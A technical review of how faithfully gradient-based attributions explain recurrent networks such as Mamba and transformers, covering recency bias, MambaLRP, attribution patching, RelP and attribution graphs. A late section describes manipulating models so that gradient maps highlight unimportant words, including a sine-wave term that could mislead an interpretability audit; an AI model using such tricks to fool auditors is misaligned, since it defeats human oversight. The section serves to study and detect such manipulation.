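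Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$. This preserves the ranking but makes all methods keep the same number of words on average. They then repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the curve.

Huang and Chan included no recurrent network, but the same bias would affect a comparison between architectures. An LSTM whose scores are concentrated on the last few words would keep little text, while a transformer with more even scores would keep much more. The transformer would then have an advantage even if both sets of scores were equally faithful.

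The correction did not make gradients clearly successful in current transformers. Averaged over five datasets, plain gradients beat random scores at choosing words to keep in both language models tested, Llama and Mistral (areas of 0.500 against 0.427 in one and 0.467 against 0.365 in the other). When the test instead removed the highest-scoring words, gradients beat random scores in one model (0.878 against 0.779) but not in the other (0.490 against 0.499). Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed that much context to do the task or whether the methods had misranked the most important words.

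## Recurrent networks that have residual connections

BERT has residual connections and the LSTM has recurrence, so the comparison in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cannot separate the effects of these two features. Newer networks such as Mamba (2023), RWKV (2023) and xLSTM (2024) carry a state through time like an LSTM, but stack their layers with residual connections and normalisation like a transformer. The quality of their gradient scores should be similar to a transformer's if residual connections determine it, and to an LSTM's if recurrence does.

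Most published results are for Mamba, and they are mixed. Mamba's gradients favour recent tokens, as an LSTM's often do. But gradient × input does about as badly on Mamba as random scores, although it found single planted tokens every time in tests on an LSTM.

### One product of decay factors

Mamba is a state-space model, a recurrent network whose state changes linearly from step to step. Each layer handles every component, or channel, of the token vectors separately and keeps a small state vector $h_t$ for it. If $x_t$ is the channel's input at step *t*, then

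$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Earlier state-space models used the same *A*, *B* and *C* at every step. Mamba computes them from the current token:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(W_\Delta x_t), \quad A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \quad B_t = \Delta_t W_B x_t, \quad C_t = W_C x_t$$

The softplus function is always positive, and $A$ is diagonal with negative entries, so every diagonal entry of $A_t$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. A large step size $\Delta_t$ erases much of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step size near zero keeps the old state and adds almost nothing from the token.

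The layer then multiplies $y_t$ by a gate computed from the same token, and a residual connection adds the block's input to the result. A short convolution before the state update also mixes a few neighbouring tokens.

Because $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C_k$ depend only on token *k*, the gradient for an earlier token *s* is simple. Leaving out the convolution and writing it for a single channel:

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} = C_t \left(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} A_k\right)\left(\frac{\partial A_s}{\partial x_s}\,h_{s-1} + \frac{\partial (B_s x_s)}{\partial x_s}\right)$$

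The last bracket is the sum of the token's effect on how much of the older memory survives and the effect of what it writes. The same product of decay factors scales both effects. This product has the same form as the forget-gate product on an LSTM's cell-state path, but a Mamba layer lacks the LSTM's other path, through the hidden state.

The product equals $\exp(A\sum_k \Delta_k)$, so it depends on the sum of the step sizes in between. If an entry of *A* is −1 and each step size is 0.01, 61% of the gradient remains after 50 steps, the same as with forget gates of 0.99. If each step size is 0.1, only 0.7% remains.

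Residual connections link layers at the same position, so they do not shorten the gradient's path between positions. A gradient path can split the distance among several layers, but it still picks up one decay factor per step, except for the few steps that a convolution can skip. A transformer's attention can cover any distance with a single attention weight. Depth does help Mamba by adding more paths. A distance of 50 steps can be split between two layers in 49 ways, and among more layers in far more ways, so the gradient of a deep network can fall more slowly with distance than that of a single layer.

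### Recency bias

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that the gradient in one layer has an exponential bound:

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le K e^{-\kappa (t-s)}, \qquad \kappa = \ln\frac{1}{A_{\max}}$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor at any step, and *K* does not depend on the distance. The theorem covers Mamba, RWKV and several related networks. How much it restricts them depends on the trained decay factors. The bound halves about every 7 steps if the largest factor is 0.9, but only about every 700 steps if it is 0.999.

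The decay is substantial in practice. In Mamba models of several sizes, Wang, Cai and colleagues found that the gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with distance. This happened both before and during training, so the bias toward nearby tokens cannot come only from the training text. They also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's gradients were large at the start and end of the text and small in the middle, while Mamba's were concentrated on the nearest tokens. Over the last 128 tokens, Mamba's fell exponentially faster. Both families have residual connections, so these connections are not enough to give a recurrent network a transformer's distribution of gradients.

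The low gradients for early tokens are largely correct, judging by a test that corrupted the input. The group trained four kinds of network to classify 1,024-pixel images, feeding in the pixels one at a time and reading the answer after the last. They then added noise to either the last 32 pixels or the first 32. The table gives the resulting accuracy. Guessing among the ten classes would give 0.1.

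| Network | No noise | Noise in last 32 pixels | Noise in first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.126 | 0.658 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.150 | 0.466 |
| H3, an earlier state-space model | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.654 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.535 | 0.447 |

Noise in the last row of the image removed almost all of Mamba's and RWKV's accuracy, while noise in the first row had little effect. H3 was also biased toward the last row, but much less so, which means the strength of this bias varies a lot between state-space models.

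Large language models can also have a recency bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues hid false statements, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in long documents and asked models about them. Mamba-Codestral-7B retrieved the statements less accurately when they were near the beginning of the document, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, did not depend on where they were.

More layers can extend the reach, but only up to a point. The group trained Mamba models of 16 to 72 layers and found that deeper models at first made better use of long contexts. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, however, models with more than 48 layers did worse than models with 16. The group attributes this to over-smoothing, in which the vectors of different tokens become too similar, and measured that this happens faster in Mamba than in a transformer of the same size.

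### Mamba as implicit attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote the state update as a weighted sum over tokens, like an attention head:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right)B_j$$

Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. There are also many more matrices, since each channel has its own. A tiny vision model built on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while the comparable transformer has 3 heads.

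The weight $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ is also the gradient of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$ when *A*, *B* and *C* are held constant. An implicit attention map is therefore a gradient map that omits each token's effect on how the state decays, is written and is read.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf combined these matrices across layers using attention rollout, which adds an identity matrix for each residual connection and multiplies the results. They tested the resulting maps on image classifiers by blacking out pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. Mamba did better than the transformer when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first (18.8 against 20.6, lower is better), but worse when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first (41.9 against 43.5, higher is better).

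They warn against using such figures to decide which network is more explainable. They suggest that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower both of its figures.

Different versions of the vision model take their output from different positions in the sequence of image patches. The maps show that, on average over the test images, the patches closest to the output position had the most influence. The bias therefore depends on distance from that position.

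### What goes wrong with gradient × input

Decay explains why early tokens get small gradients, but Mamba has another problem. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, looked for the places where gradient × input breaks conservation, the rule that scores should add up to the output. Besides normalisation, they found three:

- **The SiLU activation**, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. At *x* = −2 the output is −0.24, but gradient × input gives a score of +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Their repair treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant in the backward pass.
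- **The state update.** The parameters *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the tokens, so tokens get extra credit through them. The repair treats all three as constants.
- **The output gate.** It doubles the total score, as an LSTM's gates do. The repair gives half of the score to each of the two signals it multiplies.

The second problem occurs only in recurrent networks whose parameters depend on the input. Suppose three tokens pass through a single state update and contribute 2, 1 and 1 to an output of 4 at the last position. This example uses fixed step sizes to keep the arithmetic simple.

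| Token | Gradient × input | Score with *A*, *B* and *C* constant | Fall in output when the token becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Last | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 4 | |

Gradient × input counts every token twice, once for its content and once for its effect on $B_j$. The last token also gets credit for the whole output, because it determines $C_t$, which maps the state to the output. This biases gradient × input towards the last token even without decay. The credit has some justification, since zeroing the last token would remove the whole output. Whether tokens should get credit for their effects on $B_j$ and $C_t$ is the same dispute as whether they should get credit for their effects on attention weights.

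Removing this credit helped a great deal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed tokens or image patches from the lowest attribution score to the highest, then from the highest to the lowest, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. Their measure is the difference between the areas under the two curves. Random attributions give about zero, and a negative value means the order is worse than random. With all the repairs, Mamba-130M reached 1.978 on SST-2 and a vision model reached 4.715 on ImageNet. Without the repair to the state update, the values fell to 0.577 and 0.144. Leaving out the gate repair gave 1.721 and 4.022, and leaving out the SiLU repair gave 1.943 and 4.618.

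They also tried giving the whole score to the state-update signal and none to the gate, as the usual rule for LSTMs does. This scored 1.577 and 3.592, worse than leaving the doubling uncorrected, so a rule that works for an LSTM's gates doesn't necessarily work for Mamba's.

### How the methods compare on Mamba

The table gives the same measure for two larger language models on SST-2 and for the vision model.

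| Method | SST-2, Mamba-1.4B | SST-2, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.106 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.383 | −0.675 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.431 | 0.452 | 2.427 |
| LRP without the three repairs | 0.961 | 0.820 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

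Gradient × input is no better than random in these recurrent networks, even though they have residual connections throughout. Its score was negative in nine of the twelve combinations of four text datasets and three model sizes. Integrated gradients had positive scores in all twelve.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the poor results to noisy gradients, but the SmoothGrad results fit this explanation only for the smallest model. On Mamba-130M, SmoothGrad scored well above zero on all four text datasets, including 1.377 on SST-2, where gradient × input scored 0.078. On both larger models, it scored below zero on all four, which means the order it produced was reliably backwards. If noise were hiding a good signal, averaging the gradients should have revealed it. However, SmoothGrad added noise with the same standard deviation, 0.15, for every model, which may have been too strong for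 the larger ones.

LRP without the three repairs uses the standard rules for linear, convolution and normalisation layers. In linear and convolution layers, these rules give the same scores as gradient × input. If this version otherwise follows the ordinary gradient, fixing normalisation alone accounts for about three quarters of MambaLRP's advantage over gradient × input on SST-2. That would match the results for transformers, where normalisation was also the larger problem. But on ImageNet this version scored 2.548, while a version that repaired normalisation, SiLU and the gate but not the state update scored only 0.144. Either the repairs interact strongly, or the version without the three repairs handles the state update differently.

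MambaLRP does not change the network's predictions, recurrence or residual connections, so the large improvement must come from how the backward pass treats products and normalisation. It is also fast, taking 0.031 seconds for one explanation on Mamba-130M, compared with 0.034 for gradient × input and 0.97 for integrated gradients.

Recurrence alone does not make gradient × input unreliable either. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) tested it on small LSTMs that added or subtracted two numbers placed in a sequence. For addition, the scores correlated with both numbers at above 0.99. For subtraction, the correlation was 0.98 with the first number and −0.99 with the second, which have the correct signs. These tasks are much simpler than classifying text, but the planted-token results for single tokens are consistent with these findings.

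### Distant tokens that still matter

Distant tokens can still be important even when relevance declines with distance on average. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had Mamba-130M continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and used MambaLRP to find the ten tokens most relevant to each generated token. Most were near the end of the context, but some came from across its whole length. When the model completed a sentence with the year 1972, for example, the highlighted tokens included dates from earlier in the text.

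Llama-3, a much larger transformer, also favoured tokens near the end, though it used more tokens from the middle distance. Llama-2's scores were the most evenly spread, but beyond its training length of 4,096 tokens, its output was nonsense and the highlighted tokens were mostly line breaks and the start-of-text marker. An even spread across positions therefore doesn't show that the scores are good.

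In another test, Mamba-2.8B had to find a passkey hidden in repetitive text. It answered correctly in one case, but MambaLRP gave high relevance to a room number that happened to contain the same digits. Changing the room number would have shown whether the model's answer depended on it.

### RWKV, xLSTM and hybrids

RWKV handles decay differently. In the simplified form that Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, give for its fourth version, the state at step *t* is a weighted average of the tokens' values. An earlier token *i* has a weight proportional to

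$$e^{\,k_i - (t-1-i)\,w}$$

where $k_i$ depends on the token and *w* is a learned decay rate. A distant token can therefore make up for its distance with a large $k_i$. If *w* is 0.01, raising $k_i$ by 5 offsets 500 steps. RWKV's accuracy in the picture test nevertheless depended almost entirely on the last pixels.

Wolf and colleagues extend implicit attention to RWKV, a newer version of Mamba, and Griffin, which combines a gated recurrent layer with attention. They also include the gates, convolutions and activations that the earlier rewriting of Mamba left out. They report that their method explains Mamba better than the earlier rewriting did, and that its results for the other networks are competitive with those of the best methods for transformers. They don't test whether the networks' plain gradients are accurate.

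Wang, Cai and colleagues expect their state-space formulation to apply to xLSTM, a revision of the LSTM by a group that includes Hochreiter, but they do not work it out. Hybrid networks, which have both recurrent and attention layers, would be a particularly useful test because a gradient can reach a distant token either through one attention step or step by step through a recurrent layer. Blocking one of the two routes in the backward pass would show how much each contributes to a token's score, without changing anything else about the network.

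### The missing comparison

Mamba has residual connections, but it still showed recency bias and gradient × input was still inaccurate, which counts against residual connections as a sufficient explanation. Recurrence explains the recency bias well, but not the failure of gradient × input, because repairing the backward pass largely corrected that failure in the same networks.

Neither result answers the original question about BERT, which concerned the gradient norm. The MambaLRP comparison does not include the norm, and the measurements of gradient size in Mamba and Pythia show how it varies with position, not whether it identifies decisive tokens. Even if Mamba has a recency bias, a planted token could still have the largest norm, particularly in short texts.

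Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M are nearly a matched pair. They are similar in size, and Ali, Zimerman and Wolf note that both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. But they also differ in gates, convolutions and position encoding. A clean experiment would train four small networks on the same data, one for each combination of recurrence or attention, with or without residual connections, and plant the same tokens in each network's input. The networks would have to be shallow enough for the versions without residual connections to learn the task.

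Wang, Cai and colleagues varied decay alone by fixing one decay factor in each Mamba channel at 1. This gives the gradient a path through time along which it does not shrink, much like a residual connection between time steps. They trained the networks to look up one of 256 stored pairs, and the change raised accuracy in a two-layer network from 36% to 56%. Fixing one factor at 1 and another at 0 raised accuracy in a four-layer network from 34% to 82%. They did not compute attribution scores on this task, but the decisive token is known for every question, so a later study could compare the gradient norms of the original and modified networks.

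## When a gradient predicts the effect of a change

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but explanations usually concern large ones, such as deleting a word or replacing what part of the network computed. In any architecture, a gradient is a reliable explanation to the extent that it predicts the effect of the larger change. If an input *x* changes by $\delta$, the output *f* changes by

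$$f(x+\delta)-f(x) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \cdots$$

Here *g* is the gradient at *x*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature (how fast the gradient changes). The first-order approximation keeps only $g\cdot\delta$, the gradient times the change. If the curvature between the two points never exceeds *M*, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}M\|\delta\|^2$. This bound grows with the curvature and with the square of the size of the change.

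The slope of a sigmoid at a logit of 2 is 0.105. Lowering the logit by 0.1 lowers the probability by 0.0109, and the approximation gives 0.0105. Lowering the logit by 1, a change ten times larger, lowers the probability by 0.150, but the approximation gives only 0.105, an error about 110 times larger.

The exact effect is the average gradient along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, multiplied by $\delta$. Using the gradient at $x$ instead works when it is close to that average. If the gradient fluctuates over distances much shorter than the change, its value at $x$ predicts the average poorly. Residual connections can improve the prediction if they keep the gradient steady over the whole distance from $x$ to $x+\delta$. For a deleted word, that distance is much longer than the small steps between SmoothGrad's noisy copies.

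The gradient norm ignores the direction of a change, so it does not predict the effect of any particular change, such as deleting a word. The first-order approximation therefore does not guarantee that the norm will find planted tokens in BERT, though the norm has done so in experiments.

### Redundancy

Gradients can correctly predict the effect of removing each input alone but fail to predict the effect of removing several together. Suppose the output is min(1, *a* + *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1. The output is flat wherever *a* + *b* exceeds 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, as the gradients predict. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, although the gradients predict no change.

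| Output | Gradient for each input | Fall after removing one input | Fall after removing both | Integrated gradients for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *a* + *b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *a* × *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who removed one input at a time would also conclude that neither input matters in the first function. For the product, adding the two gradients overestimates the effect, predicting a fall of 2 when the real fall is 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero add up to the correct total for both functions, but they give the same scores whether the two inputs can replace each other or are both necessary. Telling these cases apart requires removing the inputs together as well as one at a time.

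### Attribution patching

In language models, researchers now often use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the value of an internal component, such as one attention head or one unit of a feed-forward block. Activation patching measures this effect directly. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", overwrites one component's value with the value it has when the city is Beijing, and records how the prediction changes.

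Each component requires its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion feed-forward units to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these runs with the first-order approximation:

1. Run the model on the original prompt *x* and on the altered prompt $x'$, and store the value of every component both times.
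2. Choose a number *L* that measures the behaviour, such as the logit for "Spain" minus the logit for "China".
3. Run one backward pass on the original prompt to get the gradient of *L* with respect to every component.
4. For each component *n*, take the dot product of its gradient with the difference between its two values:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

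Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. Apart from its sign, the formula is gradient × input with the altered prompt as the baseline instead of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applied the same approximation to the connections between components.

Kramár's group tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, measured the true effects in that order with real patching, and counted the forward passes needed to find the largest ones. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

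This supports using the estimates as a filter. Real patching reveals when the estimates have ranked a component too high, but a component ranked too low may never be patched. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on important components that the gradient misses, and did not report how closely the estimated effects matched the real ones in size.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The first cause of missed components is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions with values 1 and 0. It gives the first a weight of $\sigma(2q)$, where *q* is the query, the signal that determines where the head attends. The original prompt has *q* = 3 and the altered prompt has *q* = −3.

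| Method | Estimated change in the head's output |
|---|---|
| Real replacement of *q* | −0.995 |
| Ordinary gradient × change | −0.030 |
| Average of 10 gradients between *q* = −3 and *q* = 3 | −0.994 |
| Recomputed attention weights × their gradient | −0.995 |

The ordinary gradient misses nearly the whole effect because the attention weight is on a flat part of the sigmoid. The last row uses the correction from AtP\*, the improved method from Kramár's group, which recalculates the attention weights with the new query and uses the gradient only for what happens after attention. Doing this for all queries and keys (the vectors that queries are compared with) takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

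A component can also affect the output through two routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, re-estimates the effect each time, and averages the absolute values with a small correction. When it blocks the layer that carries the −0.90, the estimate is 1.00. In a 24-layer network, the final estimate would be about 0.05, which is still too low, but the component is much less likely to be missed.

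This second repair needs one backward pass per layer. It matters less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts, the attention repair alone for attention components over many prompts, and ordinary attribution patching for feed-forward units over many prompts. They suggest real patching for whole layers, since there are fewer layers to test and replacing one is a larger and less linear change.

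### Averaging gradients along a path

Averaging gradients at points between a component's two values handles saturation without a special rule for attention. If the points lie on a straight line between those values, the estimated effect approaches the exact one as the number of points grows. Some versions interpolate the model's input instead, so the component's value may not follow a straight line and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to become exact.

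Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used 10-point averages to find the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. They worked with features, which are directions in the model's activity that a separate network had learned to pick out. Features are easier to interpret than single units. To test a selection, they set everything else to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 100 features preserved most of it, while it took about 1,500 ordinary units to preserve half. This tests whether the selected parts are sufficient together, but it does not measure how well the individual estimates correlate with the effects of real replacements.

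### Normalisation and relevance patching

Attribution patching also fails on the residual stream, the running sum that the residual connections carry from layer to layer. Nanda attributes this to the stream's large values and to layer normalisation. To see how normalisation can distort the estimate, suppose the network divides a vector by its length and outputs the first component minus the second. The original vector (1, 0) gives 1, and the replacement (0, 1) gives −1. The true change is therefore −2, but the gradient at the original vector predicts −1.

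The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −1), so the estimate is only −1, while the true change is −2. Normalisation makes the output independent of the original vector's length, so the gradient misses the effect of removing that vector. Holding the length constant in the backward pass changes the gradient to (1, −1) and the estimate to −2, which is correct. This fix depends on the two vectors having similar lengths. If the replacement is (0, 2), the true change is still −2, but the estimate with the fix is −3.

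Relevance patching, or RelP, applies this repair throughout the network. It keeps the difference between the two values but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added MambaLRP's repairs for activation functions and gates, and left attention unchanged.

They compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the real effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

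| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

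RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. All eight have residual connections, but the ordinary gradient still failed almost completely on GPT-2 large's feed-forward outputs. The experiment changed several backward rules at once, so it cannot separate the effect of normalisation from that of the activation functions.

RelP's weakest results came from the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where the correlations leave 61% to 70% of the variation in real effects unexplained. Testing a second model of that size would help show whether size is the cause. Even a correlation of 0.99 does not guarantee that the method predicts each effect accurately, because correlation does not measure whether the estimates have the right magnitude, and a few components with very large effects can dominate it.

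### Attribution graphs

Another way to make gradients reliable is to simplify the model until they are exact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced attribution graphs. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute built from interpretable features. They then built a simplified model for a single prompt by fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt and adding constant error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

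Attention and normalisation are both linear when their weights and factors are fixed, so the input to a feature *t* is a sum over the earlier features *s*:

$$z_t = \sum_s w_{s\to t}\,a_s + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature *s*, and the weight $w_{s\to t}$ combines all the linear paths from *s* to *t*. This weight is the gradient of $z_t$ with respect to $a_s$, and it stays the same however much $a_s$ changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change in $a_s$ therefore gives the exact effect on $z_t$ through each link in the graph. For longer chains, the prediction is exact only if no feature in the chain switches on or off.

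The exactness applies to the simplified model and comes from leaving out what determines the attention weights. In the earlier example, the query *q* determined whether the head output nearly 1 or nearly 0, but *q* gets a score of zero when the attention weights are fixed. An attribution graph can therefore show that a head copied a name from one position without explaining why the head attended to that position. The graph also leaves the error terms unexplained. Changing a feature in the real model also changes the attention weights and normalisation factors, so the result can differ from the graph's prediction. Checking a graph therefore requires intervening on the original model.

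### Redundant components in small transformers

Redundancy also appears to make gradients misleading in trained networks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short lists of integers and tested them on longer lists. Each network had 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward blocks. Ye ranked these 20 components by the length of the gradient with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when Ye replaced a component's output with its average.

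The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting networks, which differed only in their random seeds, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Heads that the gradient overrated were concentrated in the second layer, and those it underrated were concentrated in the last. Part of this pattern arises because gradients in the second layer were on average 3.3 times as long as those in the last. Ranking components within each layer would avoid that problem.

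In the sorting networks, removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the overrated components together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from single removals and suggests that the components compensate for one another.

The factor of 14 exaggerates the effect because it divides the joint loss by the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. Each sorting network had about 3.5 overrated heads. If the joint test removed all of them, the single losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times as large. That ratio would still be strong evidence of redundancy on average, though one network lost 9 points per component when they were removed singly and only 14 when they were removed together.

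Because of redundancy, the gradient ranking can also be more accurate than single removals suggest. In the sorting networks, removing the two most overrated components together lowered the score by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated, so the high gradients had identified components that mattered as a group. For reversal, removing the overrated pair lowered the score by only 10.1 points, compared with 36.4 for the underrated pair.

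Ye's result is a reason not to treat gradient size as importance, as people often do when deciding which parts of a network to delete. It is weaker evidence about attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient with respect to a component's output by a specific change in that output. Gradients with respect to weights describe the effect of a small training adjustment to those weights, which is less like removing the component.

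### Learned and target-centred attribution

One response to redundancy is to test components in groups and learn a ranking from the results. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a score that starts at zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k* and keeps roughly the top *k* components, while the others move towards their values on an altered prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the partial network preserves the original answer. Because *k* varies, the method learns a single order that has to work for both small and large selections.

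Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first update matches gradient × input with the average score subtracted, computed on the partly replaced network. Averaged over the random choices, one step gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct mistakes because each new gradient comes from a network in which many components have already changed.

On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve showing how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains as more components are kept. It can exceed 1 because a partial network may favour the answer more strongly than the full network. The score gives most weight to large selections. On a second measure that rewards small selections, integrated gradients did about as well or better for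 some types of component. A learned order also cannot show that two components are interchangeable. For min(1, *a* + *b*), it has to put one input first, although either would do.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither training nor an altered prompt. The method takes the direction in the final layer that raises the predicted token's logit and propagates it backwards through the network with activations held fixed. At each attention head, it splits the direction between the content the head moves and the signals that determine where the head attends. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction propagated to that point.

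They compared their scores with real patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same task of choosing the right name. The ordinary correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly arbitrary. A method can therefore be good at finding the few important heads even when its full ranking is poor.

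They also scored input tokens in the same model. One test zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, and another zeroed all the other embeddings. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two probability curves, where higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
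| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Single gradients were close to random in most of these tests, while averaging gradients along a path helped on all three. Both tests zero out many tokens at once, so their results depend on joint effects that a gradient at the original input cannot capture. Jantsch and colleagues warn that their method may also be less accurate where curvature is high or components interact strongly. Their method also explains only a single logit, so it misses components that help an answer by suppressing competing answers.

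### Randomised weights and disguised gradients

Attribution scores can look reasonable without depending much on what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working down. Maps of plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals in the backward pass, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Gradient × input maps still resembled the picture, because the gradient is multiplied by the picture itself.

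Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran related tests on transformer text classifiers in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They compared explanations between models that differed only in their random starting weights, and between trained and untrained models. In both tests, the similarity of the explanations was not what they expected.

Attribution scores from trained and random networks can be expected to show some similarity. BERT's first normalisation would still favour tokens with small embeddings if every later layer were random, and the position bias that Chowdhury measured also exists before training. Comparing a model's scores with those from a randomised copy can therefore show how much of the scores comes from embeddings and position. But a difference between the two sets of scores is only weak evidence that a method is faithful, since a method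 that returned random numbers would also produce one.

Gradients can also be made misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a network to have large gradients at chosen tokens, such as "the" and "of", while contributing almost nothing to the prediction, then merged its layers with those of a normal model. On text classification, natural language inference and question answering, the merged models kept the original predictions, but gradient-based maps highlighted unimportant words.

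A formula shows why this is possible. Add the following term to a model's output, where *v* is a vector of length 1 and *x* is the embedding of an irrelevant word:

$$0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\; v\cdot x)$$

Adding a rapid wave to the model's output changes the output by at most 0.001, but can change the gradient at that word by as much as 10. Deleting the word would expose the misleading gradient, because the wave can alter the result of the deletion by no more than 0.002. Integrated gradients would also expose it if the average were exact, but a hundred points are far too few to follow such a rapid wave. Nothing in ordinary training favors adding such a wave, but the possibility matters when someone uses gradients to audit a model whose developer might benefit from a misleading explanation.

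### Checks before relying on a gradient

The most informative check is to make some of the changes whose effects the gradient estimates. A user can delete or replace the highest-scoring tokens or components, plus a random sample of low-scoring ones, and plot the measured effects against the estimates. The low-scoring sample is essential because it can reveal important tokens or components that the method missed.

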